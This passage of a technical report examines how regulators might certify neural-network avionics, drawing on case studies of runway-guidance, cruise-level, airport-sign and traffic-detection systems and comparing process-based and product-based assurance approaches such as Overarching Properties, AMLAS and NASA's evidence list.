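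| Problem | Cause | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| It lost the runway for a few seconds on four approaches | Sharp turns, with a computer so slow that it searched for the runway only every 1.4 seconds | Estimated the position until it found the runway again |
| It failed to lock onto the intended runway on two approaches | A parallel runway was also in view | Recognised its high uncertainty and gave no guidance |
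| It locked onto something beside the runway on two approaches | False detections, with the out-of-distribution monitor switched off | Gave wrong guidance |
| It misjudged distance and height | The database had the wrong runway width | Gave slightly wrong guidance |
| It briefly tracked a river between airports | Two bridges made the river look like a runway | Treated it as a runway |

The lost locks show that assuming errors are independent can be misleading. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate that if a system misses the runway in 10% of images, with each miss independent of the others, and drops it after five misses in a row, it has only a 1.6% chance of losing the runway during five minutes of tracking. In the flights, one sharp turn could affect many images in succession, and the system lost the runway on about a fifth of its approaches, each of which lasted only a minute or two. Faster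 hardware should help, but turns would still be a shared cause of successive misses.

The team classed wrong guidance without a warning as a major failure, so the allowed rate is about one per 100,000 flight hours. It happened at least twice in little more than three hours. That is not a fair estimate for a finished product, because the monitor meant to prevent it was not ready. Balduzzi and colleagues say the newer version easily recognises both cases and withholds guidance. The flights are good evidence that the system needs the monitor, but no evidence that the monitor works in the air.

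The calculated distance is proportional to the runway width in the database, so if the database gave 30 metres for a runway 32 metres wide, the system would report every distance 6% too short. Learning assurance would not find this database error, which is unrelated to the networks, but the ordinary safety assessment should.

As the light faded, the system began its guidance later, though still more than 1 nautical mile out. It did not engage for the last landing, which took place after dark. That landing was outside the permitted conditions, so the failure does not violate a requirement. However, the FAA pilots reported that in the evening the system failed to detect a runway they could see, which means a pilot cannot judge by eye whether the system should be working.

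### The W-shaped process under FAA rules

Balduzzi and colleagues compared the W-shaped process with the ten groups of objectives in DO-178C. They found the existing outputs sufficient for four groups, including configuration management and quality assurance. For the other six, a supplier would add outputs such as a data management plan, dataset requirements and an analysis of the network's performance. They also propose an analysis of how well the data cover the requirements, alongside DO-178C's report on structural coverage. This analysis examines only the inputs, so it cannot reveal functions that no requirement calls for.

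The comparison shows that the two processes can fit into one project plan, but not that the FAA accepts the result. The report describes what Daedalean did at each step without giving an FAA verdict on the process, and a notice at the front says that the report's conclusions do not necessarily represent the agency's views.

The team also left important steps unfinished. Besides the missing test set, the flight computer used a graphics processor and software that the team had not developed to DO-178C. The team therefore tested the data and training steps much more thoroughly than the final verification or the move to flight hardware. A later FAA-sponsored study of runway alignment, by Paul, Prince and colleagues, instead bases its safety argument on general "Overarching Properties".

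### Collins's cruise-level function

Collins Aerospace chose a much easier function. Its Recommended Cruise Level software uses a small neural network to replace an algorithm that needs a lot of computing power. The software is DAL D because it only suggests an efficient altitude, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

Collins chose the function mainly to try out the approval process. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, told a business aviation conference that the function offered no new capability and that Collins worked with the FAA for more than a year (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). Because the function had low criticality, Collins and the FAA could concentrate on what evidence a network needs, without much risk if they got something wrong.

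The evidence was of the kinds described earlier for the issue paper process, and the FAA agreed in an approved issue paper that these could show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, say the issue paper applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment.

This is the clearest regulatory success among the four cases, but it is only an agreement about evidence, which Collins would still have to produce for the actual equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues give no error rates, test sizes or pass marks, so another supplier can learn what kinds of evidence the FAA accepted but not how much.

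The old algorithm probably made the evidence much easier to produce. It can presumably calculate the right answer for any input, so Collins could create test cases easily and without human labels. A camera system has no comparable source of correct answers.

### Reading airport signs under DO-178C

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, tried to meet the existing software standard instead of negotiating a new means of compliance. Their hypothetical system finds airport signs in camera images while an aircraft taxis, and ordinary software then reads the text. They considered three uses of the same network:

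- reading the sign aloud to the pilot, at DAL D;
- braking automatically if the pilot ignores a warning about a "do not enter" sign, at DAL C;
- steering an autonomous aircraft, at DAL B or A.

They worked through only the first in detail. They took about 1,000 images of four airports from a flight simulator, kept 500 of them, and added about 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network had to find at least 95% of the signs, and it found more than 99% in the combined test images.

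That score is weaker evidence than it seems. The network did worse on the test images at first, so the team examined its failures, corrected the data and retrained it several times, which turned the test set into development data (see the section on unseen inputs). Even a perfect result on 50 independent real images would show only, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 6%, which is not quite enough for the requirement. The measure the team calls "precision" is the number of correct detections divided by the number of real signs, so false alarms do not lower it. Separate robustness tests did include objects that had text on them but were not signs.

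The DAL D analysis covers 11 objectives for development and verification:

| DO-178C objective at DAL D | How the team dealt with it |
|---|---|
| Develop high-level software requirements | Workaround: counted the training images as part of the requirements |
| Check that they comply with system requirements, and trace them | Workaround: used one set of requirements for both levels, and reviewed the training images against it |
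| Check that they are accurate and consistent | Workaround: extended the usual review to the training images |
| Pass derived requirements to the safety assessment | Treated all requirements as derived, but made no formal safety assessment |
| Develop the software architecture | Left out, as ordinary software work |
| Load the software on the target computer, and show that it is compatible | Left out, as ordinary software work |
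| Show that the software meets its requirements and is robust | Tested it on a PC with normal and abnormal images |
| Cover the requirements with tests | Sorted the test images by requirement and reviewed them |

The second, sixth and seventh rows each combine two objectives. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a developer can meet all the objectives at DAL D. Their conclusion is plausible because the parts they left out are mostly conventional, but they demonstrated only some of it.

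The central workaround is to treat the training images as requirements. Redman and colleagues had judged that a training set could not adequately replace a specification. Dmitriev and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also writing requirements in words, for example that a sign must be 10 to 30 pixels high, and checking the images against them. But they use the same requirements for the system and the software, which removes a check. If someone forgot to mention signs at night, reviewers would have no separate higher-level document to compare against and find the omission.

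From DAL C upwards, the team had no complete solution for structural coverage or for verifying low-level requirements. It was considering measures of neuron coverage, simulated scenarios and a monitor to detect unusual neuron activity. It also considered using two dissimilar networks to reduce the level from C to D, but EASA's later guidance rules out such a reduction inside a single ML constituent.

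In a talk to the industry's standards group, *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II*, Schumann (2022) claimed that the workflow could meet every objective at DAL C as well as DAL D. The published abstract does not explain how the workflow overcomes the obstacles at DAL C, so the claim for that level needs more support than the one for DAL D.

### Daedalean's traffic detector and the approvals due in 2025

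In December 2021, Daedalean applied to have its traffic detector approved under a supplemental type certificate, which covers a modification to an existing aircraft type. According to the company's undated roadmap, the FAA produced an issue paper in April 2022 and EASA produced a certification review item. In the roadmap, Daedalean aimed for DAL C certification in 2023 for both the detector and the landing system, with the latter used as a pilot assistant. An upgrade to DAL B, for automatic emergency landings, was to follow in 2024.

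The DAL C target is hard to reconcile with the second CoDANN report, whose hazard analysis points to DAL B even for a function that only advises the pilot. Daedalean may have narrowed the function or argued for a lower severity, but the roadmap includes no hazard assessment. The plan for DAL B also conflicted with the limit in EASA's Issue 02, which was published in 2024, the year of the planned upgrade.

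Daedalean was not the only applicant. Bezzecchi and colleagues say several manufacturers and equipment suppliers had started certification projects with EASA, and the first formal approvals were due by the end of 2025. They do not name the companies or products.

Daedalean's roadmap, Evans's report and the paper by Bezzecchi and colleagues record no approval of the detector or of any other neural network avionics. All three predate the end of 2025, so they do not show whether EASA kept to its schedule or what it approved in 2026. Until someone confirms an approval, a supplier can cite the FAA's agreement with Collins as a precedent for evidence, but cannot cite a certified product.

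### From small functions to harder ones

| Case | DAL | Evidence | Main result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing guidance | C for advice, A for autonomous landing | 230,000 images, a safety analysis and two flights | Useful guidance on most approaches, but large errors on unfamiliar runways | Research report, with no FAA verdict on the process |
| Cruise-level advice | D | Network design, data, training and test results | The FAA accepted these kinds of evidence | Approved issue paper, not a product approval |
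| Airport signs | D, with C to A for other uses | 500 synthetic and about 50 real images | More than 99% of signs found | Claim that existing objectives can be met; hypothetical system |
| Traffic detector | C, as a target | Not given in the roadmap | Not given in the roadmap | Issue paper and review item in 2022; certification unconfirmed |

The Collins case shows that a regulator can accept evidence for a neural network under existing rules. It is a much weaker guide to whether suppliers can produce enough evidence for a harder function. The Collins system is at DAL D, which doesn't require suppliers to measure structural coverage. Its pilot can ignore bad advice, and an older algorithm can supply the correct answers. A camera system that helps a pilot at DAL C needs structural coverage measurements and has no older algorithm to supply the correct answers, though the pilot can still ignore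 bad advice. An autonomous camera system has the same two difficulties and no pilot to reject its errors.

More data would help with some of this. Evans reports that Iris Automation flew more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train a camera system for avoiding traffic. If a supplier reserved that many independent encounters for testing and its detector never failed, the supplier could claim with 95% confidence that the detector fails in fewer than 1 in 5,600 encounters. That would easily meet the target of 1 in 100 for pilot advice in the previous section's worked example, but not the target of 1 in 10,000 for autonomous flight.

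Even a large test may not include the scene that causes a failure. A cruise-level adviser takes only a few numbers as input, so engineers can set limits for each one and sample the combinations. The conditions a landing system may encounter are harder to list. Over Florida, the system mistook a river with two bridges for a runway. No reasonable test list would have included that scene, and the team found the error only because the aircraft happened to fly past the river.

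## Whether a development process is the right evidence

A supplier could follow every step of the W-shaped process and still build a landing system that identifies a river as a runway. The main dispute about learning assurance is therefore whether a regulator should rely mostly on evidence of how the developers worked or on tests and analysis of the finished network.

### The case for a controlled process

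The argument for process evidence is based on the limits of testing, which led aviation to rely on disciplined development to keep errors out of software. The committee behind ED-324/ARP6983 wants to take the same approach to neural networks. At an FAA meeting in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE presented the draft as a set of objectives for controlling development, with more demanding objectives where a failure would have worse effects.

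Some errors are also visible only in the development records. For example, if a team splits its video frames at random between training and test sets, the test set will be full of near-copies of training images, and the test results will make the network look better than it is. An examiner needs the record of the split to see this.

Process evidence supports the data and the tests much better than it supports the network itself. In conventional development, a reviewer can check the output of each step against the output of the previous one. Training produces millions of weights that nobody can review in this way, and two teams that follow the same plan but start from different random weights can get networks that fail on different images.

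Bezzecchi and colleagues report the FAA's objection that the draft standard emphasises the development process over evaluation of what is deployed. Pham (2025), the FAA's chief scientific and technical adviser on machine learning, gives a reason for this view in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*. Engineers set an item's requirements at system level, whatever method its developer will use, so verification of those requirements should not depend on the method either.

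The two sides partly agree. Pham also expects applicants to show development assurance for the item, the system and the aircraft. At a meeting summarised in RTCA's *January Plenaries*, Pham credited standards such as DO-178C with supporting aviation's good safety record. The committee calls its draft performance-based, because safety in machine learning depends ultimately on meeting thresholds for performance and error.

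A statement in the committee's own slides helps the FAA's case. It describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. For a detector that is allowed to miss 3% of aircraft, "correct" can only mean that it stays within that error rate, and the supplier has to evaluate the finished model to show that.

### The FAA's six characteristics

The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for six named properties (see the section on choosing a certification route). The first two columns of the table below follow Bezzecchi and colleagues, and the third lists suggested evidence for a network that finds runways.

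| Characteristic | Meaning | Evidence for a runway network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the modelling data | Distance between the predicted and labelled runway corners, using checked labels |
| Behaviour | The output inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Tests across the ODD, and tests with darkness, fog and scenes without a runway |
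| Expected error | A statistical measurement of error when the model makes predictions | Miss rate at airports kept out of training, with an upper bound |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | Calibration of the network's stated errors, checked by condition |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | Movement of the predicted corners under measured camera noise, blur and glare |
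| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover all valid inputs | Number of independent approaches in each cell of the ODD |

The list is useful because it leads to numbers that a regulator can question. If a network places the runway corners within 2 pixels on its modelling data but only within 20 on new runways, the difference between precision and expected error shows that the network generalizes poorly.

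But the list doesn't remove the need for process evidence. A supplier can show data completeness only with records of what the team collected, because completeness isn't a property of the deployed model. The expected error is also meaningless unless the team actually kept the test airports out of training.

The definition of unintended behaviour is too narrow because it covers only inputs outside the operational design domain (ODD). Over Florida, the landing system twice locked onto something beside the runway during an approach. If the conditions were within its ODD, this would count as an ordinary error and be averaged with the others, even though nobody intended the system to behave that way.

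### Overarching Properties

A structured safety argument is a third option. The supplier states a claim, lists the premises it depends on, and attaches evidence to each premise. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", which are doubts that would make the argument fail. The FAA and NASA are considering one such approach, Overarching Properties, as the basis for an alternative means of compliance. It requires a product to have three properties:

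- Intent: the written description of the intended behaviour is correct and complete compared with the behaviour people want.
- Correctness: the implementation matches that description under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the description doesn't require has no unacceptable impact.

The landing-gear horn in the first section shows how intent, correctness and innocuity differ. Intent would fail if the pilots also needed a warning at 800 feet and nobody wrote that down. Correctness would fail if the programmer typed 50 feet instead of 500. The forgotten maintenance switch that silences the horn is a failure of innocuity.

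The properties don't require a particular development process. A supplier could support one premise with a mathematical proof and another with flight tests, if the regulator finds the argument convincing.

### A runway alignment system at DAL A

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the three properties to a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway centreline after touchdown. The FAA sponsored the report (DOT/FAA/TC-26/20), but it is not FAA policy. The GE team had already tried the approach on a DAL D function and wanted a harder case.

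Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate unit. In each unit, a filter rejects unusual images and a network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and the angle between the two. The flight management system compares the three results and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

The network uses images that were shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels for an earlier public model, so it has 128 inputs and only about 2,300 parameters. All 179,327 training images come from one simulated runway and one simulated camera on the right wing, so the nose and left-wing units would need their own training data.

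The team reports a single error score that combines the squared errors in position and angle. The network trained on all lighting conditions scored between 2.7 and 3.7 in the morning, afternoon and under overcast skies, but 15.7 at night. A network trained only on morning images scored 103 at night. Because the score adds the two errors, it is hard to relate to a hazard. If the units are metres and degrees, 15.7 could mean a typical position error of about 4 metres with no angle error, or a typical angle error of about 4 degrees with no position error.

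The arguments for the three properties work as follows:

1. For intent, the supplier must show that the requirements are correct, complete and verifiable, and that the development data suit the foreseeable operating conditions.
2. For correctness, it must show that the training was appropriate and that the network meets its requirements on qualification data. The qualification data must be separate from everything the developers used, and the supplier tests both the trained network and its implementation on the target hardware.
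3. For innocuity, it must identify every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable impact. It then mitigates each one through a requirement on the network component or on the equipment that receives its output.

The third argument differs from the original idea of innocuity. Nobody can identify the parts of a network that no requirement calls for, so Paul and colleagues look for harmful behaviour instead. They count any network output that could lead to a failure at a higher level as a failure condition, even if occasional wrong answers are normal for a network.

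This is a sensible way around the problem, but it makes innocuity depend on a complete list of failure conditions. Paul and colleagues concede that completeness is hard to prove for systems operating in the real world. If a system responds to an unanticipated scene in a way that isn't on the list, the argument fails, as a test plan would.

Their example requirements show that much work remains. One requires each unit to calculate the angle to the centreline, but it doesn't specify how accurate the angle must be and omits the aircraft's sideways position, which the steering also needs. A reviewer who applied the intent argument strictly would reject this requirement.

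Another requirement is that the flight management system announce a failure when all three units disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. If the units use similar networks, darkness could make them agree on a wrong answer, and the system would announce nothing. Waiting 10 cycles also delays the announcement. At 6 cycles a second, an aircraft rolling at 60 knots would cover about 50 metres in that time, and with a heading error of 4 degrees it would drift about 3.6 metres sideways. In the version without a pilot, an announcement helps only if another system can take over.

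Paul and colleagues present the redundancy only as a simple illustration and leave several questions open, including how to assign a failure probability to a network and how to detect its failures at runtime. Their work gives a supplier a good structure for a DAL A argument, but the supplier would still need evidence to support it.

### AMLAS and NASA's list of evidence

AMLAS, a method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, also produces a structured argument. Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021, and the committee drew on it for the draft joint standard. AMLAS has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage comes with a pattern for part of the argument, and the parts together form a safety case for the learned component.

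An engineer gets more practical direction from AMLAS than from Overarching Properties, because AMLAS's stages follow the order of the work. AMLAS has no separate claim like innocuity, though its deployment stage covers how the wider system will tolerate the model's errors. It is not specific to aviation, so a supplier would have to work out what each stage requires at DAL C.

NASA's 2024 report takes a different approach and lists the minimum evidence without imposing an argument. Agogino and colleagues group it under six headings:

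- the system and its operating context, including a valid and complete ODD;
- the requirements, which should be consistent and possible to satisfy for every expected input;
- the data and their properties;
- the model's performance, measured after training and again after implementation;
- the architecture, including monitors and filters;
- verification of all of these.

The performance requirements are particularly good. The supplier must show that its measure suits the task, follows from the higher-level requirements and accounts for the surrounding architecture. This would be difficult to show for the runway system's combined error score.

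Agogino and colleagues also suggest ways to look inside the network. One tool extracts rules of the form "if these nodes are active, the output is a runway", which engineers can then check over many inputs. Such rules could partly restore traceability, although the NASA team acknowledges that tracing requirements through to a perception network is still hard.

### One claim under each approach

Suppose a supplier claims that "the network finds the runway in the stated conditions". The approaches would support it in different ways:

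| Approach | Support for the claim | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled process | Reviewed requirements, images traced to the ODD, airports held out for testing, and a passed test | The trained weights may respond to something nobody listed |
| FAA's six characteristics | Measured error, sensitivity and behaviour of the deployed model | The test images may not match real approaches |
| Overarching Properties | An argument from the hazards to the requirements, data and tests, with a mitigation for each known failure | The list of failures may be incomplete |
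| AMLAS | A linked argument for each stage, from safety requirements to deployment | It does not define the evidence needed for each DAL |
| NASA's list | Evidence under all six headings, including a reason for the chosen error measure | It does not settle how much evidence is enough |

The claim is also less precise than it looks, because it can be true even if the network always fails in one of the stated conditions. If the network finds the runway on all of 3,000 independent test approaches, the supplier can say with 95% confidence that the network misses the runway on fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches. Suppose that 1 approach in 5,000 combines a wet runway with a low sun, and that the network never finds the runway then. The chance that the test contains no such approach is about 55%, and the overall miss rate would still be well within the limit.

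A process that covers every pair of ODD parameters would force the team to collect such approaches if those parameters include wetness and the sun's position. With Overarching Properties, a safety engineer might think of glare from a wet surface and require a monitor for it, which would protect the aircraft without improving the network. Under the FAA's characteristics, the team would find the failure if it tested that combination separately. If nobody thinks of the combination, all of these methods depend on luck. Process evidence is therefore most useful for deciding what to test, and product evidence for deciding whether the network passes.

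### Duplicated approval and its cost

Industry's strongest practical complaint is that suppliers may have to satisfy two regulators in different ways. In *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, a NASA presentation to the FAA, Neogi (2024) warned that the lack of suitable assurance already makes development uneconomical. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* calls for regulators to recognise each other's safety findings and not to act in isolation. Bezzecchi and colleagues also propose joint pilot projects in which the FAA and EASA would review the same product together.

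However, much of the expensive evidence can serve both regulators. The 510 hours of planned encounters for the traffic detector's test set would help establish both the FAA's expected error and EASA's generalization bound. The added cost to a supplier would be mainly for documents, meetings and any tests that only one regulator wants. That could still be too much for a small product, and neither Neogi nor the association gives figures.

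The two systems also differ in scope. The association considers bias and discrimination important but outside the remit of aviation safety regulators, while EASA has to take account of the EU's AI Act. How much work EASA's wider scope adds depends on the product. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) judged EASA's ethics, human factors and explainability objectives not applicable to its system, because the flight crew never interacts with it.

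### Objectives without accepted methods

Another objection is that regulators tell suppliers what to show but not how to show it. According to *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler et al., 2024), EASA's guidance does not specify how to translate aviation requirements into specific areas of AI research, where the same question often has many answers.

Luettig and colleagues tested the guidance on a small system that identifies the lights connected to an avionics computer from their electrical properties. The system serves cabin lighting, at DAL D, and emergency lighting, at DAL A. They left 13 of EASA's objectives or sub-objectives uncovered, including the generalization bounds (LM-04 and LM-14) and the final check of the data (DM-08). Seven of the 13 don't apply at DAL D, so the missing methods matter most for emergency lighting, the more critical function. Others concern plans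 and procedures outside the project's scope.

EASA replies that flexible objectives allow better methods to emerge, and it commissioned the MLEAP project to find some. EASA expected empirically verified tools for assessing data, but the project found that experts still had to interpret the results.

Switching to a safety argument doesn't solve this. Luettig and colleagues also wrote an Overarching Properties argument for the emergency lighting and found defeaters in it. They could not show that their list of operating conditions was complete, that they had tested enough, or that they had found every source of unintended behaviour. These are largely the same gaps, but the argument makes it clearer which claim each one undermines.

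### Whether the process makes models safer

None of the trials in the previous section compared a network built under the W-shaped process with one built without it. A fair experiment would give the same task to several teams, have only some of them follow the process, and measure all the networks on a sealed test set. Without such a comparison, a regulator has little direct evidence that completing the whole process leads to a safer network.

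Supporters of the process approach can point to its long record with conventional software. That record is encouraging but not decisive, because redundant equipment, trained pilots and regular maintenance also help keep aircraft safe, and because people can review conventional software line by line.

The case for individual steps is stronger. In Daedalean's landing system, holding out whole runways exposed errors about ten times larger than random splitting did, so that rule clearly gives a regulator better information. Separating the people who collect the data may also help. In Luettig and colleagues' project, a third person gathered extra measurements at different temperatures. These happened to include another type of green light that behaved like a blue one, and the anomaly detector accepted it. The team hadn't listed that type of light as a condition to test, so a strict check against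 its list would have missed the problem.

These examples support giving credit for steps whose effect a supplier can demonstrate, but they don't justify treating a complete set of documents as proof that the network is safe.

### Whether a network needs special treatment

Some engineers reject separate rules for machine learning. Evans reports that Kyle Ford of Collins thinks engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, however they implement it. The Aerospace Industries Association likewise wants regulators to judge the system instead of the model, and to set no higher safety requirements for machine learning than for conventional systems with the same risk.

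It is reasonable to hold neural networks and ordinary software to the same safety requirements, but that doesn't mean the same evidence is enough for both. Functional tests of ordinary software are backed by readable code, traceability and structural coverage. A network lacks much of that support, so the same tests justify less confidence in it. Ford's position therefore suits Collins's cruise-level function better than it suits a camera system, because the old algorithm can presumably check the function's answers. On the same panel, JG Durand of Joby Aviation said developers must prove that their training data fully represent the weather, lighting and geometry the aircraft will meet, which developers of ordinary code don't have to do.

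The FAA's statements are compatible with both views. Its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning rules out relying on traditional design assurance, but in the context of systems that keep improving during their operating life. The association makes a similar distinction and considers current certification largely suitable for models frozen after training. That is too optimistic for image networks, given the gaps in traceability and coverage.

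Reactions to EASA's NPA 2025-07 show that "the same standards" can also mean opposite things. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants regulators to certify AI to the same standards as any other aircraft system. But the association concludes that "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. Read literally, this position would exclude most neural networks that process camera images, however well they performed in tests.

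EASA requires explanations that let operators understand a system's limits and intervene, and it restricts the criticality of the first systems. For a pilot's traffic display, this compromise is better than a ban, because pilots can use the system safely without understanding every weight in the network. But they need to know when the system is likely to miss an aircraft, and the supplier can establish that only by testing the finished system in the conditions where it will fly.
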